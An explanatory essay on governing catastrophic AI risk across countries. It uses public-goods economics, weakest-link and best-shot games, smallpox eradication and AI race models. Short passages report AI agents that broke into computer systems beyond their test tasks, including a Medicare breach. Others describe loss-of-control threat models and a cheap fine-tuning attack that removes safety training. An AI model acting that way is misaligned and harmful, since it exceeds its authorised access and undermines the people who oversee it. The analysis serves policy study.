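1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment
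2. a company team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, explicitly covers training and asks companies to ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Those provisions address the 2026 incidents more directly than the EU's trigger does. But Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the commitments only "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way to enforce them. A government abroad cannot require a signatory to hand over an audit, and the commitments do not apply to developers that did not sign.

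Private lawsuits could add some pressure on developers. Duball also reports that a class action in a San Francisco court accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer-fraud law in the Hugging Face attack. The plaintiffs invoke SB 53 to argue that the agents' autonomy does not excuse the company. If they win, developers will have a stronger reason to secure their tests, but the ruling will have come only after the attack.

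### What happens if only local firms carry the duties

A country that cannot regulate a foreign developer can still regulate the local firms that adapt the developer's model for hospitals, banks or schools. But Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that weak duties imposed only on these firms can make the final product less safe than it would be with no regulation.

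Their model has a developer that moves first and a specialist firm that then adapts the technology. In the simplest version, the developer brings safety from zero to $\beta_0$, and the specialist raises it to $\beta_1$. The product earns revenue $r\beta_1$, of which the developer receives a share $\delta$. Each firm's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds:

$$U_G = \delta r\beta_1 - c_0\beta_0^2, \qquad U_D = (1-\delta)r\beta_1 - c_1(\beta_1-\beta_0)^2$$

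Here $U_G$ is the developer's profit, $U_D$ is the specialist's, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ determine how much safety costs each firm. Suppose $r=2$, both cost parameters are 1, and the firms split revenue equally. Without regulation, each firm adds 0.5 units of safety, so the product's total safety is 1 and each firm earns 0.75.

Suppose a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.9. The developer can then spend nothing on safety, because the specialist must meet the requirement alone. Safety falls to 0.9, while the developer's profit rises to 0.9 and the specialist's drops to 0.09. If the regulator instead requires 0.6 from the developer and 1.2 in the finished product, safety rises to 1.2 and each firm earns 0.84. Both firms earn more than they would without regulation because each can rely on the other's contribution.

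The full model also includes performance and lets the firms bargain over how to split revenue. In a study since published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Laufer and colleagues find that weak rules backfire in many settings where the unregulated developer would invest something in safety and the specialist would make a profit. Weak rules backfire in fewer circumstances as customers pay more for performance relative to safety, according to SingularityHub's *Weak AI Regulation Could Be Worse Than None at All*. Real supply chains also have many more firms than the model.

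That last condition on payment leads to a different conclusion for catastrophic risk. A hospital may pay extra for a model that makes fewer errors with its patients, but it has little reason to pay for protection against an epidemic that the same model helps someone start abroad. If the developer was already investing little in that kind of safety, a weak downstream rule has little investment to displace. The rule may then do no extra damage, but it also does little good, since a hospital supplier cannot repair the developer's test environment or guard the weights. The economic model covers only the safety of the finished product and leaves out harm that occurs before there is a product to sell.

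### How much harm needs a release?

Market rules can reasonably be defended on the grounds that the pre-release incidents of 2026 involved exposed files and break-ins to computer systems, but nothing close to mass death. Anthropic also judged that the models in its cybersecurity incidents stayed within the exercises they had been given, sometimes tried to stop, and were unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing them to conduct a cyberattack. The Medicare breach is harder to dismiss on those grounds, because OpenAI's agent was researching health spending.

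Many serious harms also require outsiders to have access. Someone seeking an AI model's help with a biological weapon must be able to use one, which normally means a released model or stolen weights. Wide use also creates more opportunities for error. If a large market requires developers to test for dangerous capabilities before release, people elsewhere may benefit from the same safeguards, especially if the developer sells one version worldwide. The EU can therefore protect countries that have no AI law, even though its rules are designed for its own market.

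This argument is strongest for misuse and for developers that need customers in large markets. It is weaker for loss of control, which could begin with an agent working inside the company that built it. A careful developer that finds a model too dangerous to release may keep it for internal research or give it to a few organisations. That reduces the chance of misuse, but it also puts the model out of reach of most of the world's regulators when its capabilities are most worrying.

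## How do countries' separate safety efforts add up?

When a harm can reach everyone, each country's safety depends partly on what other countries do to prevent it. Economists study this as a problem of *global public goods*, which are benefits that no country can be kept from enjoying and that one country can enjoy without leaving less for others. The end of smallpox is an example, because it protects people everywhere, whether or not their government helped. Each government therefore has a reason to *free-ride*, or wait for others to pay. A national government can overcome free riding at home by taxing everyone, but countries have to supply global public goods voluntarily, as the economist Scott Barrett points out in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006).

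### Sum, minimum and maximum

How strong the temptation to free-ride is depends on the *aggregation rule*, the way separate contributions combine into the total supply of the good. Let $x_i$ be the contribution of country $i$ and $X$ the level of the good that everyone receives. The three basic rules are:

$$X=x_1+x_2+\dots+x_n \qquad X=\min(x_1,\dots,x_n) \qquad X=\max(x_1,\dots,x_n)$$

Cuts in greenhouse gas emissions follow the sum rule, since a tonne has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from. The level of a *weakest-link good* equals the smallest contribution (the minimum rule), while the level of a *best-shot good* equals the largest (the maximum rule). Vaccine discovery is close to a best-shot good, because the world needs only one laboratory to succeed.

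Suppose countries A, B and C contribute 2, 5 and 9 units. The table gives the level of the good under each rule and the effect of one more unit from each country.

| Rule | Level of the good | One more unit from A | One more unit from B | One more unit from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 16 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Minimum | 2 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum | 9 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

Under the minimum rule, anything B and C do above 2 units adds nothing until A raises its own effort. Under the maximum rule, A's and B's efforts add nothing, and B would have to add more than 4 units to raise the level.

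The American economist Jack Hirshleifer introduced the minimum and maximum rules in 1983. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) recounts his example of the minimum rule, a circular island with a dike around it. Each islander maintains the stretch of dike along their own land, and the sea comes in at the lowest point and floods everyone. His example of the maximum rule was a ring of anti-missile batteries around a city, firing at a single incoming nuclear missile. Whether the city survives depends only on whether the best shot destroys the missile.

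### Why free riding is mild under one rule and severe under another

In an example with three identical countries, when the good is at level $X$, a further unit is worth about $12-X$ to each country, so the benefit shrinks as the level rises. Each country bears a cost of 6 per unit of its own effort. A country acting alone would stop at $X=6$, where its benefit from a little more effort equals the cost.

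Under the sum rule, the three countries together also stop at 6, because no country gains by adding more itself once the total reaches that level. But an extra unit benefits all three countries, so the best total for the group is 10, where $3(12-X)=6$. The group falls short because each country ignores the two-thirds of the benefit that goes to the others.

The maximum rule gives the same two numbers, 6 instead of 10, but one country makes the whole contribution. After it has contributed 6, smaller efforts by the others add nothing, so they contribute nothing and still benefit. In practice the maximum rule is often worse than the sum rule, because each additional unit of effort tends to be harder for a country than the last. Countries can ease that burden by dividing the work under the sum rule, but not under the maximum rule, where one country has to do it all.

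Under the minimum rule, raising the level by one unit takes a unit of effort from every country and costs 18 in total. The best level for the group is therefore where $3(12-X)=18$, which gives 6, the same level each country would choose for itself. A country that free rides by cutting its effort from 6 to 5 is worse off, because the level falls for it too, and it saves 6 but loses a benefit of 6.5. Its neighbours' effort cannot replace its own, just as a neighbour's high dike cannot protect an islander who has left a gap.

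### Many equilibria, and the country that sets the level

This result assumes that all three countries start at 6. Suppose instead that each contributes 3. A country that goes up to 4 spends 6 more and gains nothing, because the other two still hold the level at 3. A country that drops to 2 loses more than it saves. All three therefore stay at 3, and by the same reasoning they could stay at 1 or at zero. Each of these outcomes is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no country can gain by changing only its own choice. Each country is better off at level 6, where its net benefit is 18, than at level 3, where it is 13.5, or at level zero, where it is nothing.

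Let $\bar{x}_i$ be the level that player $i$ would choose if everyone else were sure to match it. In *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, Cornes and Hartley (2007) prove the general result that every common contribution between zero and the smallest $\bar{x}_i$ is an equilibrium, and that all players prefer the higher equilibria.

The problem is worse when countries are unequal. Suppose the third country values a further unit at only $8-X$. It wants to stop at 2, so the other two also stop at 2, even though they would be willing to go to 6. The best level for the three together would be about 4.7. A poor country that is willing to do more but can afford only 1 unit has the same effect, because it limits everyone to 1.

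The economist Hal Varian worked out which party decides the outcome under each rule. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, was interested in computer systems that depend on the work of many programmers and administrators, but the results apply to any group. Party $i$ receives value $v_i$ if the system works and pays $c_i$ for each unit of effort. Its expected payoff is

$$v_iP(X)-c_ix_i$$

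where $P(X)$ is the probability that the system works. The party's benefit-cost ratio is $v_i/c_i$. Under the minimum rule, the party with the lowest ratio determines the highest level the group can sustain. Under the sum and maximum rules, the party with the highest ratio normally does all the work and the others free-ride.

The party with the highest ratio of value to cost does the work, even if another party could do it at lower cost. Suppose A values success at 10 and pays 1 per unit of effort, while B values it at 30 and pays 2. B's ratio is 15 and A's is 10, so B does the work at twice what it would cost A.

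Varian also found that as a group grows, reliability tends to rise when efforts add up (the sum rule) and fall when the smallest effort decides the outcome (the minimum rule). This assumes that the parties value success equally but have different costs. Each newcomer might have the lowest cost in the group, which helps under the sum rule, or the highest, which hurts under the minimum rule.

It isn't obvious which of the many weakest-link equilibria a group will reach. Hirshleifer expected the best one, and Varian gives a reason. If the parties act in turn and see one another's choices, the first can contribute as much as the least willing party will accept, knowing that the rest will match it. Cornes and Hartley are less optimistic, based on slightly softer versions of the minimum rule that have only one equilibrium. In their example, identical players divide an income $w$ between private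 spending and the public good, and $\alpha$ measures how much they care about private spending. Each player contributes $w/(\alpha+1)$ in the best equilibrium under the minimum rule. But as the softer rules approach the minimum rule, each player's contribution approaches $w/(\alpha n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of players. With an income of 12 and $\alpha=1$, the best outcome is 6 each, but two players end up at 4 each and eleven players at 1 each.

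### When the extra effort still counts for something

Few real goods depend only on the smallest or largest contribution. A country that builds its dike higher than its neighbours' may still gain some protection from the extra height if a hill slows the water coming from next door. Arce and Sandler call a good *weaker-link* if the smallest contribution has the greatest effect at the margin but larger ones also help, as with pest control. With a *better-shot* good, the largest contribution matters most but the second largest still adds something. For example, Albert Sabin's oral polio vaccine was useful even though Jonas Salk had already produced an injected one.

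Cornes and Hartley cover the whole range with one formula:

$$X=\left(x_1^{\rho}+x_2^{\rho}+\dots+x_n^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

When $\rho=1$, this is the ordinary sum. It approaches the smallest contribution as $\rho$ falls towards minus infinity, and the largest as $\rho$ rises towards infinity. Even moderate values of $\rho$ come close to these limits. For contributions of 2, 5 and 9, $\rho=-5$ gives about 2.0 and $\rho=5$ gives about 9.1.

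Free riding can return if the minimum rule is relaxed even slightly. In one of Arce and Sandler's examples, two countries can each contribute 0, 1 or 2 units at a cost of 2 per unit. If both contribute 2, each receives a benefit of 8 and keeps 4 after costs. But if one cuts back to 1, the benefit falls only to 6.5, and the country that cut back keeps 4.5. In the only stable outcomes, one country contributes 1 unit and keeps 1, while the other contributes nothing and keeps 3. Both would be better off if each contributed 2. In another of their weaker-link examples, where the value of extra effort falls more slowly, full contribution by both countries is stable. Predicting how countries will behave therefore requires knowing how much a country loses when it falls slightly behind the rest, as well as knowing that the good is roughly weakest-link.

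Their better-shot example has a more favorable result. Its stable outcomes include one country contributing 2 units and the other 1, which is better for the larger contributor than doing everything alone and no worse for the smaller one.

### What happened in the laboratory

Economists have tested these predictions by paying people to play the games. Harrison and Hirshleifer compared all three rules in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* (1987, published in a journal in 1989). When players moved in turn, the results strongly confirmed the theory, with the least free riding under the minimum rule and the most under the maximum. When players chose at the same time, they got only part of the way to the theoretical ideal.

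John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil showed in 1990 that simultaneous choices can leave everyone worse off. Their players repeatedly picked an effort level from 1 to 7. Everyone earned more when the lowest choice in the group was higher, but for any given minimum, players earned less the higher their own choice. Each person earned $1.30 a round if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. In groups of 14 to 16 people, the minimum fell to 1 and stayed there, while most pairs who kept the same partner reached 7. Nobody in the large groups gained from a low minimum, but each person had to trust more than a dozen others not to choose a low number.

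A later experiment added uncertainty about how much effort is enough. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, divided 580 students in Vienna into groups of ten and gave each student 20 tokens. Each of the first ten tokens a student contributed cost €0.10, and each of the rest cost €0.50. Every contributed token earned each group member €0.05, but each member lost €15 if the group missed a threshold. Under the minimum rule, every member had to reach the threshold individually, while under the sum rule only the group's total counted.

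Some groups knew the threshold was 150 tokens in total, or 15 each. Others knew only that it was between 100 and 200 in total, or between 10 and 20 each. The students played once without communicating, then joined new groups and played again after making nonbinding pledges about how much they would give. The table shows the average chance that a group reached its threshold.

| Rule | Threshold | Without pledges | With pledges |
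|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Known | 30% | 90% |
| Minimum | Uncertain | 2% | 15% |
| Sum | Known | 30% | 60% |
| Sum | Uncertain | 37% | 50% |

When groups knew the threshold and could make pledges, the minimum rule worked better than the sum rule, because everyone knew how much to contribute and that nobody could make up for a shortfall. That success disappeared when the threshold was uncertain, although average contributions barely changed. About 5% of the students in the minimum-rule groups with an uncertain threshold gave nothing after the pledges. If one person in twenty gives nothing, about 40% of randomly formed groups of ten will include at least one such person. Under the sum rule, other members could partly make up for them.

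The sum results are less settled than the minimum results. In an earlier experiment on which Carlsson and colleagues based their design, uncertainty reduced the success rate under the sum rule from 80% to 7%. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that their students may have done better because they largely kept their pledges. Their study also used equal players and small amounts of money. Governments can bargain for years, watch what others do and pay one another, but they also differ far more in what they want and can afford.

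### When one country gains by breaking ranks

In the book *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett classifies global public goods by the cooperation they need. Anomaly (2009), who reviewed the book, describes three of the classes as points along a range:

- *Single best effort*: one country can supply the good, for instance by deflecting an asteroid.
- *Aggregate effort*: some or most countries must contribute, as in slowing climate change.
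- *Weakest link*: every country must contribute, as in eradicating polio.

Barrett also discusses *coordination*, such as agreeing on the languages that pilots and air traffic controllers use. Countries have little reason to break such a standard once others follow it.

*Mutual restraint* is harder because each country would prefer to keep doing something while the others stop, even though all of them are better off if they all stop. Barrett's *Cross-Cutting Issues* gives the example of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Game theorists call this a *prisoners' dilemma*, and an agreement to escape it needs enforcement.

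A ban that a single violation can ruin resembles a weakest-link good, since one country's conduct determines the result for everyone, but the incentives can differ. An islander who leaves a gap in the dike saves only the cost of the missing earth and floods along with the neighbours, whereas a country that breaks a ban may gain much more than it expects to lose. If so, matching the others is not an equilibrium, and the optimistic result for identical countries under the minimum rule does not apply.

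### Smallpox: a bargain that almost failed

The eradication of smallpox is the best-known success with a weakest-link good. A disease disappears from a country when enough people are immune. If one infected person would pass the disease to $R_0$ others in a population with no immunity, the required share is

$$p_c=1-\frac{1}{R_0}$$

For polio, $R_0$ is about 6, so roughly 83% of people need immunity to stop it spreading. Barrett explains in *Global Disease Eradication* that the disease disappears from the world only if every country reaches that threshold. For smallpox, the weakest link was eventually Somalia, where the last naturally occurring case appeared in 1977.

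Wealthy countries had already stopped smallpox at home, but until it was eradicated worldwide, they had to keep vaccinating their people in case it came back. Barrett's chapter in *Cross-Cutting Issues* puts the world's benefit from eradication at about $1.35 billion a year, compared with a total of $98 million in international assistance. With future benefits discounted at 3% a year, the benefit-cost ratio is 459 to 1.

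That figure leaves out what poor countries themselves spent. According to the same chapter, they paid two-thirds of the cost of eliminating the disease within their borders, and counting that spending would lower the ratio to roughly 150 to 1. *Global Disease Eradication* gives an earlier estimate of 90 to 1, which would still make eradication an exceptionally good investment.

Individual countries also had good incentives to support smallpox eradication. The United States alone gained about $150 million a year from it, so it could have paid for all the international assistance and recovered the money within a year. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007) concludes that neither eliminating the disease nor helping poor countries eliminate it should, in theory, have been vulnerable to free riding.

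Yet money was scarce throughout the campaign. The World Health Organization (WHO) approved the campaign's initial budget by a margin of two votes, and it provided just $50,000 for each country that needed a programme. During the first seven years, donors gave a total of less than $200,000 a year in cash. Donations stayed low even when smallpox survived only in the Horn of Africa.

Several explanations are plausible. Barrett suggests that governments did not understand how much they stood to gain, and that the failure to eradicate malaria had made them cautious. Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance* gives two more reasons from Barrett's work: each rich country expected another to pay, and no strong lobby campaigned for eradication. If each rich country was waiting for another to pay, there was a best-shot problem inside the weakest-link one. Every country had to get rid of the disease,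 but any one rich country could have paid for the help that made this possible.

Smallpox was also an easier case than eradication in general. In Barrett's model, the last country with a disease considers only its own benefit from eliminating it. Once its neighbours are free of the disease, it is less likely to import infections, so it gains less from further vaccination. Eradication can therefore be worthwhile for the world but not for the last country.

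### What each rule implies for policy

If the weakest link cannot do more on its own, other countries can raise its level only by helping it, not by lecturing it or raising their own contributions. At a WHO conference in 1960, health officials urged countries to run their smallpox campaigns at the same time, but Brazil and many African countries declined to start. According to *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, a study of the lessons of smallpox eradication for malaria, dedicated funding from 1967 was critical in persuading countries to expand their programmes, even where the sums were small.

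Money is not always enough. In Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, Barrett notes that Somalia still had a functioning government when health workers stopped the disease there, and doubts the campaign would succeed today. Anomaly argues more broadly that weakest-link goods give every country a reason to care about the stability of all the others.

A country that could do more but doesn't want to needs an incentive. In the example with the reluctant third country, raising the common level from 2 to 3 would leave that country 0.5 worse off and each of the others 3.5 better off. They could pay it 1 unit and all three would gain. However, a willing country may pretend to be reluctant in order to be paid. Arce and Sandler raise the concern that countries may misrepresent what they want, but leave it out of their analysis by assuming that all players are alike.

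Penalties can also work. *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?*, a systematic review, recommends incentives or disincentives when the last country with a disease would not eliminate it out of self-interest. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, combined payments to developing countries with restrictions on trade with countries that stayed out. If countries hesitate only because they doubt one another, convincing each that the others will act may be enough.

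Varian's analysis of liability favours a *negligence rule* for weakest-link goods. A court sets a standard of care, and a party that falls below it pays for the losses it causes others. Making a party pay whenever something goes wrong, however careful it was, works less well, because parties who receive full compensation then have little reason to maintain their own part of the dike. A common standard also gives everyone the same equilibrium to aim for, out of the many possible, much as the known threshold did in Vienna. The rule assumes a court with power over all the parties, and countries generally have no such court.

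Best-shot goods need a different approach, because if every country made the same effort, most of it would be wasted. Barrett argues that one country will probably supply such a good if its own benefit exceeds the whole cost, and he is confident that someone would pay to deflect an asteroid. Anomaly is less sure, because leaders would still prefer to let another country pay if it could afford to. If no country gains enough to pay alone, several can share the cost of one project, as European governments do at the CERN physics laboratory.

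A contributor who gives money to a free rider can make both of them better off. In an example from Cornes and Hartley, two players each have an income of 8, and each player's welfare is their private spending multiplied by the level of the public good. If one player spends 4 on the good and the other spends nothing, the contributor's welfare is 16 and the free rider's is 32. If the contributor instead gives the 4 to the free rider, the free rider becomes rich enough to supply 6 units alone. Welfare then rises to 24 for the giver and 36 for the recipient.

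United Nations peacekeeping has a permanent formula for sharing costs. All members owe a share, but the five permanent members of the Security Council owe about 22% more than their share of the regular budget. The formula charges more to the countries that can veto a mission, but it does not guarantee payment. The United States withheld money from the UN and used the arrears to negotiate a smaller share.

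## Does catastrophic AI risk depend on the laxest developer?

If AI safety is a weakest-link good, the world is only as safe as its most careless developer, and extra care by everyone else achieves little. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) find that this is true of only some parts of AI safety. They treat basic safety capacity and monitoring as weakest-link goods, because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. Common standards for assessing safety need contributions from many countries, since developers could otherwise move to places with easier rules. Fundamental research is closer to a best-shot good. If one team found a way to prove mathematically that an AI system will behave as intended, everyone could use the method.

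Blomquist and colleagues also warn that calling safety a global public good can obscure who is responsible for it. The few states and companies that build the most advanced systems may find it convenient to describe safety as everybody's job. How much the laxest developer adds to the overall risk can be partly calculated.

### Adding up independent risks

Let $p_i$ be the chance that developer $i$ causes a catastrophe in a given year. If the risks are independent, so that a failure at one developer makes failure at another neither more nor less likely, the chance of a year without catastrophe is

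$$S=(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

and the total risk is $1-S$. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the figures below are only illustrations.

| Developers | What changes | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four at 0.1%, one at 2% | Nothing | 2.4% |
| Four at 0.1%, one at 2% | The four careful ones become perfectly safe | 2.0% |
| Four at 0.1%, one at 2% | The lax one improves to 0.1% | 0.5% |
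| Twenty at 0.5% | Nothing | 9.5% |
| Twenty at 0.5% | One halves its risk | 9.3% |
| Twenty at 0.5% | All halve their risk | 4.9% |

The weakest-link description works well with five developers, because nothing the four careful ones do about their own models can bring the total risk below 2.0%. If the five developers' risks stayed constant for ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 21.5%, or 4.9% if the lax developer matched the others from the start.

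The description fails badly with twenty equal developers. If each has a 99.5% chance of avoiding a catastrophe, the minimum rule puts the total risk at 0.5%, when it is really 9.5%. The danger comes from the number of developers, and there is no weakest link to fix.

When risks are small and independent, the total is close to their sum, so cutting a tenth of a percentage point helps about equally whichever developer it comes from. The lax developer matters more only because it has more risk to remove, and that risk is probably easier to reduce, since it hasn't yet taken the easy precautions. The minimum rule is therefore a fair approximation when one developer's risk is much larger than all the others' combined. But twenty careful developers at 0.1% each would together add about as much risk as the lax one at 2%.

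The assumption that developers fail independently is doubtful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on the same models or infrastructure. If a shared flaw meant that all twenty developers would fail together or not at all, the total risk would be 0.5%, as the minimum rule predicts. Whatever the pattern of dependence, the total lies between the largest single risk and the sum of all the risks, here 0.5% and 10%. But a lower chance of failure may not mean less harm, because twenty simultaneous failures could do more damage than one.

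Countries have little incentive to free ride under a strict minimum rule, but they have more when risks add up. Suppose a catastrophe would cost each of five countries 1,000, and one of them could cut its developers' risk by 0.1 percentage points at a cost of 3. The precaution is worth 1 to that country and 5 to the whole group, so the country won't pay for it even though the group would gain.

More countries make this worse. Each country's own loss from a worldwide catastrophe stays at 1,000 however many others there are, but the loss to others that it ignores keeps growing. This differs slightly from the usual explanation. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) recounts the economist Thomas Schelling's argument that the temptation to defect grows with the number of actors if each bears a smaller share of a fixed harm, but countries don't divide the harm of a worldwide catastrophe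 in this way.

### How the answer changes with the type of catastrophe

The product formula fits loss of control best. Each developer that trains or runs sufficiently capable agents separately risks losing control of them, so every additional developer adds to the total risk. But a reckless company adds almost no risk if its models are too weak to escape human control, so the pool of dangerous developers depends on who has enough computing power to train or run such agents.

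Misuse of open-weight models is closer to a true weakest-link problem. Someone planning a biological attack needs only one sufficiently capable model and can choose the one that offers the most help with the fewest obstacles. A second release of equal capability adds little for that person. Nobody can recall published weights, so the most dangerous release so far stays available and determines how much help attackers can get.

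Safeguards built into a model do little to change this. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training by *fine-tuning* it (training it a little further) on as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. The attack worked on both an open-weight model and a closed one whose developer let customers fine-tune it. So a company that never publishes its weights can still be the weak link if it sells fine-tuning access.

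A thief can choose which developer to target, but needs a model worth stealing. If five companies have equally dangerous models, the risk of theft depends on the one with the worst security. If one company is a year ahead, its security matters most, however careless its rivals are. Even if that company tests its models better than anyone else, a badly protected server can make it the greatest theft risk.

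Gradual harms follow the sum rule. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how people could be permanently disempowered without any accident, as institutions hand over more and more decisions to AI until people have no realistic way to take them back. Thousands of employers, ministries and courts would contribute to this. Shutting down the most careless developer would hardly affect the outcome, and a careful developer with a very popular product might contribute more than a reckless one with few customers.

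### The unilateralist's curse

Even a careful, well-meaning developer can do the damage. Suppose ten developers are each deciding whether to publish the weights of a similar model, and publication would do more harm than good. All ten want what is best for the world, but each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that publication is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%. With five developers, it is 41%.

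Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They show that when several well-meaning agents can each take an action that affects everyone, and each relies on its own judgement, the action will be taken more often than is best for the group. The decision falls to the most optimistic agent, who is often mistaken. They propose a principle of conformity, under which agents in this position should hold back more than their own judgement would suggest.

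A LessWrong forum reply, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, argues that the curse is weaker for agents who take their own fallibility into account. A developer that notices nine others have declined to publish should consider whether they know something it doesn't. This is a good reply for the altruists in the original argument, but a company that expects to profit from publishing has less reason to consider this, and may not know that the others considered publishing at all.

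### Races and the care of the leader

So far each developer's carelessness has been a fixed number, but competition can change it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this. Each of $n$ teams has a randomly assigned skill between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first powerful AI. It succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams.

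If everyone knows everyone's skill, the most skilled team always wins, but the size of its lead determines how careful it can afford to be. Let $\Delta$ be the gap in skill between the leader and the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety $s$, the runner-up must reduce its own safety to just below $s-\Delta$, which is also roughly its expected payoff. Letting the leader win is worth $s(1-e)$ to the runner-up. The two are equal when

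$$s=\frac{\Delta}{e}$$

so this is the safest the leader can be without tempting the runner-up to overtake it. With $e=1$ and a gap of 0.2, the leader accepts an 80% risk of disaster to stay ahead of a team that never builds anything.

Armstrong and colleagues compare this case with one in which teams know only their own skill and one in which they know nobody's. Setting $\mu=2$ in their formulas gives the following chances of disaster.

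| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's skill known | Only own skill known | All skills known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Only the winner's safety counts in this model, so a careless team that can't win does no direct harm. Extra teams still raise the risk, because the leader is more likely to have a close rival. The exception is when skill matters much more than corner-cutting and teams know only their own skill. With $\mu=10$ and full enmity, going from two teams to five then lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to beat four opponents than one.

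The finding that knowledge increases risk depends heavily on the assumption that the developer with even the smallest lead wins. If luck also affected who won, learning that a rival was far behind might make the race less intense.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model the problem over time. Two states gradually learn about a risky technology, and in each period they can deploy a version of the technology or wait until they understand it better. A more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but also raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both states. Losing the race is bad, though not as bad as a disaster.

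A state that is far behind usually waits, because cutting corners would give it little chance of winning, and so does a state that doesn't much mind losing to its rival. The dangerous laggard is hostile and fairly capable, and has a chance of winning only if it takes risks. Stafford and colleagues find that in such a race the danger can fall if the laggard catches up, because it no longer needs to take those risks. A country's carelessness therefore depends partly on its position in the race, and keeping a hostile rival slightly behind could make that rival more careless.

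### Is restraint possible between rivals?

Researchers disagree about whether two states in such a race are in a prisoners' dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, finds that the answer depends on the payoffs. In its model, exactly one of two identical countries will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. That country receives $A$ and the other receives $B$. Each country can proceed at a normal pace or accelerate by spending less on reducing risk. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of developing AGI falls from one half to $x$. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by $c$ because of the extra danger.

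The race is a prisoners' dilemma if

$$(0.5-x)(A-B)>c$$

The left side is a country's expected gain from accelerating while the other does not. Suppose $A=10$, $B=4$ and $x=0.3$, so that this gain is 1.2. With a cost of 1, each country accelerates whatever the other does, and both end up with 6 instead of the 7 they would each have had if neither had accelerated. With a cost of 2, a country that accelerates alone gets 6.2 instead of 7, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual acceleration is also stable, but it gives each country only 5. Each country then needs assurance that the other will hold back, like the islanders who could all raise their dikes or all leave them low.

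Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer race in which the countries earn returns from ordinary AI before anyone reaches AGI. Restraint is easier to sustain if those returns are higher at the normal pace and AGI is unlikely to arrive soon.

Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), believe that the race to superintelligence is this second kind of game, which they call a trust dilemma. States want above all to survive, and a threat to humanity's existence threatens every state. On that view, $c$ is so large that winning cannot justify the risk. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the related argument that the benefits of racing may be smaller than its supporters think and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race.

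Two papers reach nearly opposite conclusions about whether a large enough danger produces restraint. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the players race however large the shared catastrophe would be, because the prospect of coming second reduces the value of waiting. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues model two states that choose between pausing and racing. Based on expert surveys, they assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both states pause out of self-interest if the harm from a catastrophe is large enough compared with the benefit of winning.

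In one situation that Roussel and colleagues describe, the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake the leader. This is close to the fear behind weakest-link arguments. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, but readers can check the model's logic independently of the institute's aims.

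In the RAND model, one country's restraint does not lower the risk while its rival is racing, because both countries lose $c$ as soon as either accelerates, even if the slower one wins. This weakest-link assumption explains why mutual acceleration is always stable in the model. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the countries lose $c$ only if an accelerating country wins. If that were true in the numerical example, a country facing a racing rival would do better to hold back whenever $c$ was above 4, because its 30% chance of winning would also be a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. A government therefore has less reason to be careful alone if it believes the risk depends on the least careful developer than if it believes the risk depends on how careful the winner is.

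### Can a careful leader protect everyone?

Defences such as better software security and disease monitoring can reduce the risk from every developer, while a developer's care over its own models reduces only the risk from those models. If defences stopped half of all failures from becoming catastrophes, the total risk in the example with four careful developers and one lax one would fall from 2.4% to 1.2%. The four careful developers could not achieve that by improving their own models. To match the effect of reforming the lax developer, defences would have to stop about 79% of failures.

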